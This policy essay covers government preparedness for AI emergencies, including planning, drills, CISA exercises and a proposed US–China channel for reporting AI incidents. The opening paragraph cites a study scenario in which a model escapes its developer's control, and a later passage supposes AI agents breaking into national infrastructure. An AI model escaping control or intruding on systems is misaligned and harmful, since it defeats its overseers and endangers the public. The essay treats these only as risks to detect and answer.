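In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied three cases: a model that escapes its developer's control, a foreign theft of model weights, and a released model that helps users make biological weapons. For each, they asked how the American government would detect the danger and how it could respond. They recommended a written plan for each case, with "triggers" that would activate it, and regular drills to find the plan's faults. They noted that the government's National Preparedness Report did not cover AI risks.

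Many of their other recommendations would help officials hear about trouble sooner. In their first scenario, some employees of an AI company think its new system threatens national security but don't know whom to tell. Wasil and colleagues propose a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise AI emergencies, regular government interviews with company staff, and resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants. They also propose an emergency unit to forecast dangerous AI abilities and alert the president's security advisers.

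*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 CNAS report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, recommends making CAISI the lead agency for AI risks and funding it adequately. It also recommends regular exercises with companies and non-profit groups, and a review after each serious incident. Its proposal for compulsory testing and information sharing is a good model for a prepared action, because officials would draft the plan now but use it only if the companies' voluntary arrangements proved inadequate.

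Governments have tried some of this. In 2024, CISA ran two exercises with companies on AI security incidents. The first lasted four hours and involved more than 50 specialists. In January 2025, CISA published a guide to sharing information about such incidents. The 2025 Canadian exercise and the European one about the fictional FlowGPT tested broader decisions by senior officials. None of these efforts is a standing emergency unit like the one Wasil and colleagues proposed.

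Players in a drill know that the organisers have written a crisis, so they rarely dismiss the first clue as an accident. If about seven alarms in ten are false, most drills should end with an innocent explanation, and the organisers should score players on the resources they used before they found it. Drills should also test routine details, such as whether the deputy named in the plan still works for the organisation.

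### The US–China incident channel

A government can sometimes check a warning sign by asking the rival. In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that American and Chinese teams had discussed AI during trade consultations a few days earlier. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

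*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the wording each government published. The American text covers "SI incidents", short for super intelligence, Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text covers "AI incidents". Neither passage defines an incident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked whether the term includes a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line.

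On 10 November, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Either government would be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. But a week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

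The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The next day, Bessent told CNBC both leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Planners shouldn't rely on it until both governments publish a text defining which operations are "major".

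UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng had chaired the first round of the dialogue in September. The next round was due on 27 November, and the two governments' teams were preparing it through the existing trade talks. It is unclear from public reports whether that round took place. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri suggested that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. By early December, the governments had held at least one round of talks and agreed to build a channel, but had not shown publicly that it was working.

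The channel would be most useful after an accident that looks like an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, pointed out that if AI agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would convince the other that it had not ordered an attack.

Simply denying an attack wouldn't help much, because a guilty government would probably deny it too. Suppose Beijing thinks an intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an attack, and that Washington would say "accident" in 95 per cent of accidents and 60 per cent of attacks. The denial raises the probability of an accident only from 50 to 61 per cent. If the denial includes logs that Washington could produce in 95 per cent of accidents but fake in only 5 per cent of attacks, the probability rises to 95 per cent. The two governments should therefore agree in advance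 which records to send, such as the addresses the agents used and the time the developer stopped them.

Washington and Beijing also need to know that somebody will answer an alert. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline, which dates from 1963, exchange test messages every hour. Washington and Beijing could begin with one test message a day, sent to the duty officers who would handle a real alert.
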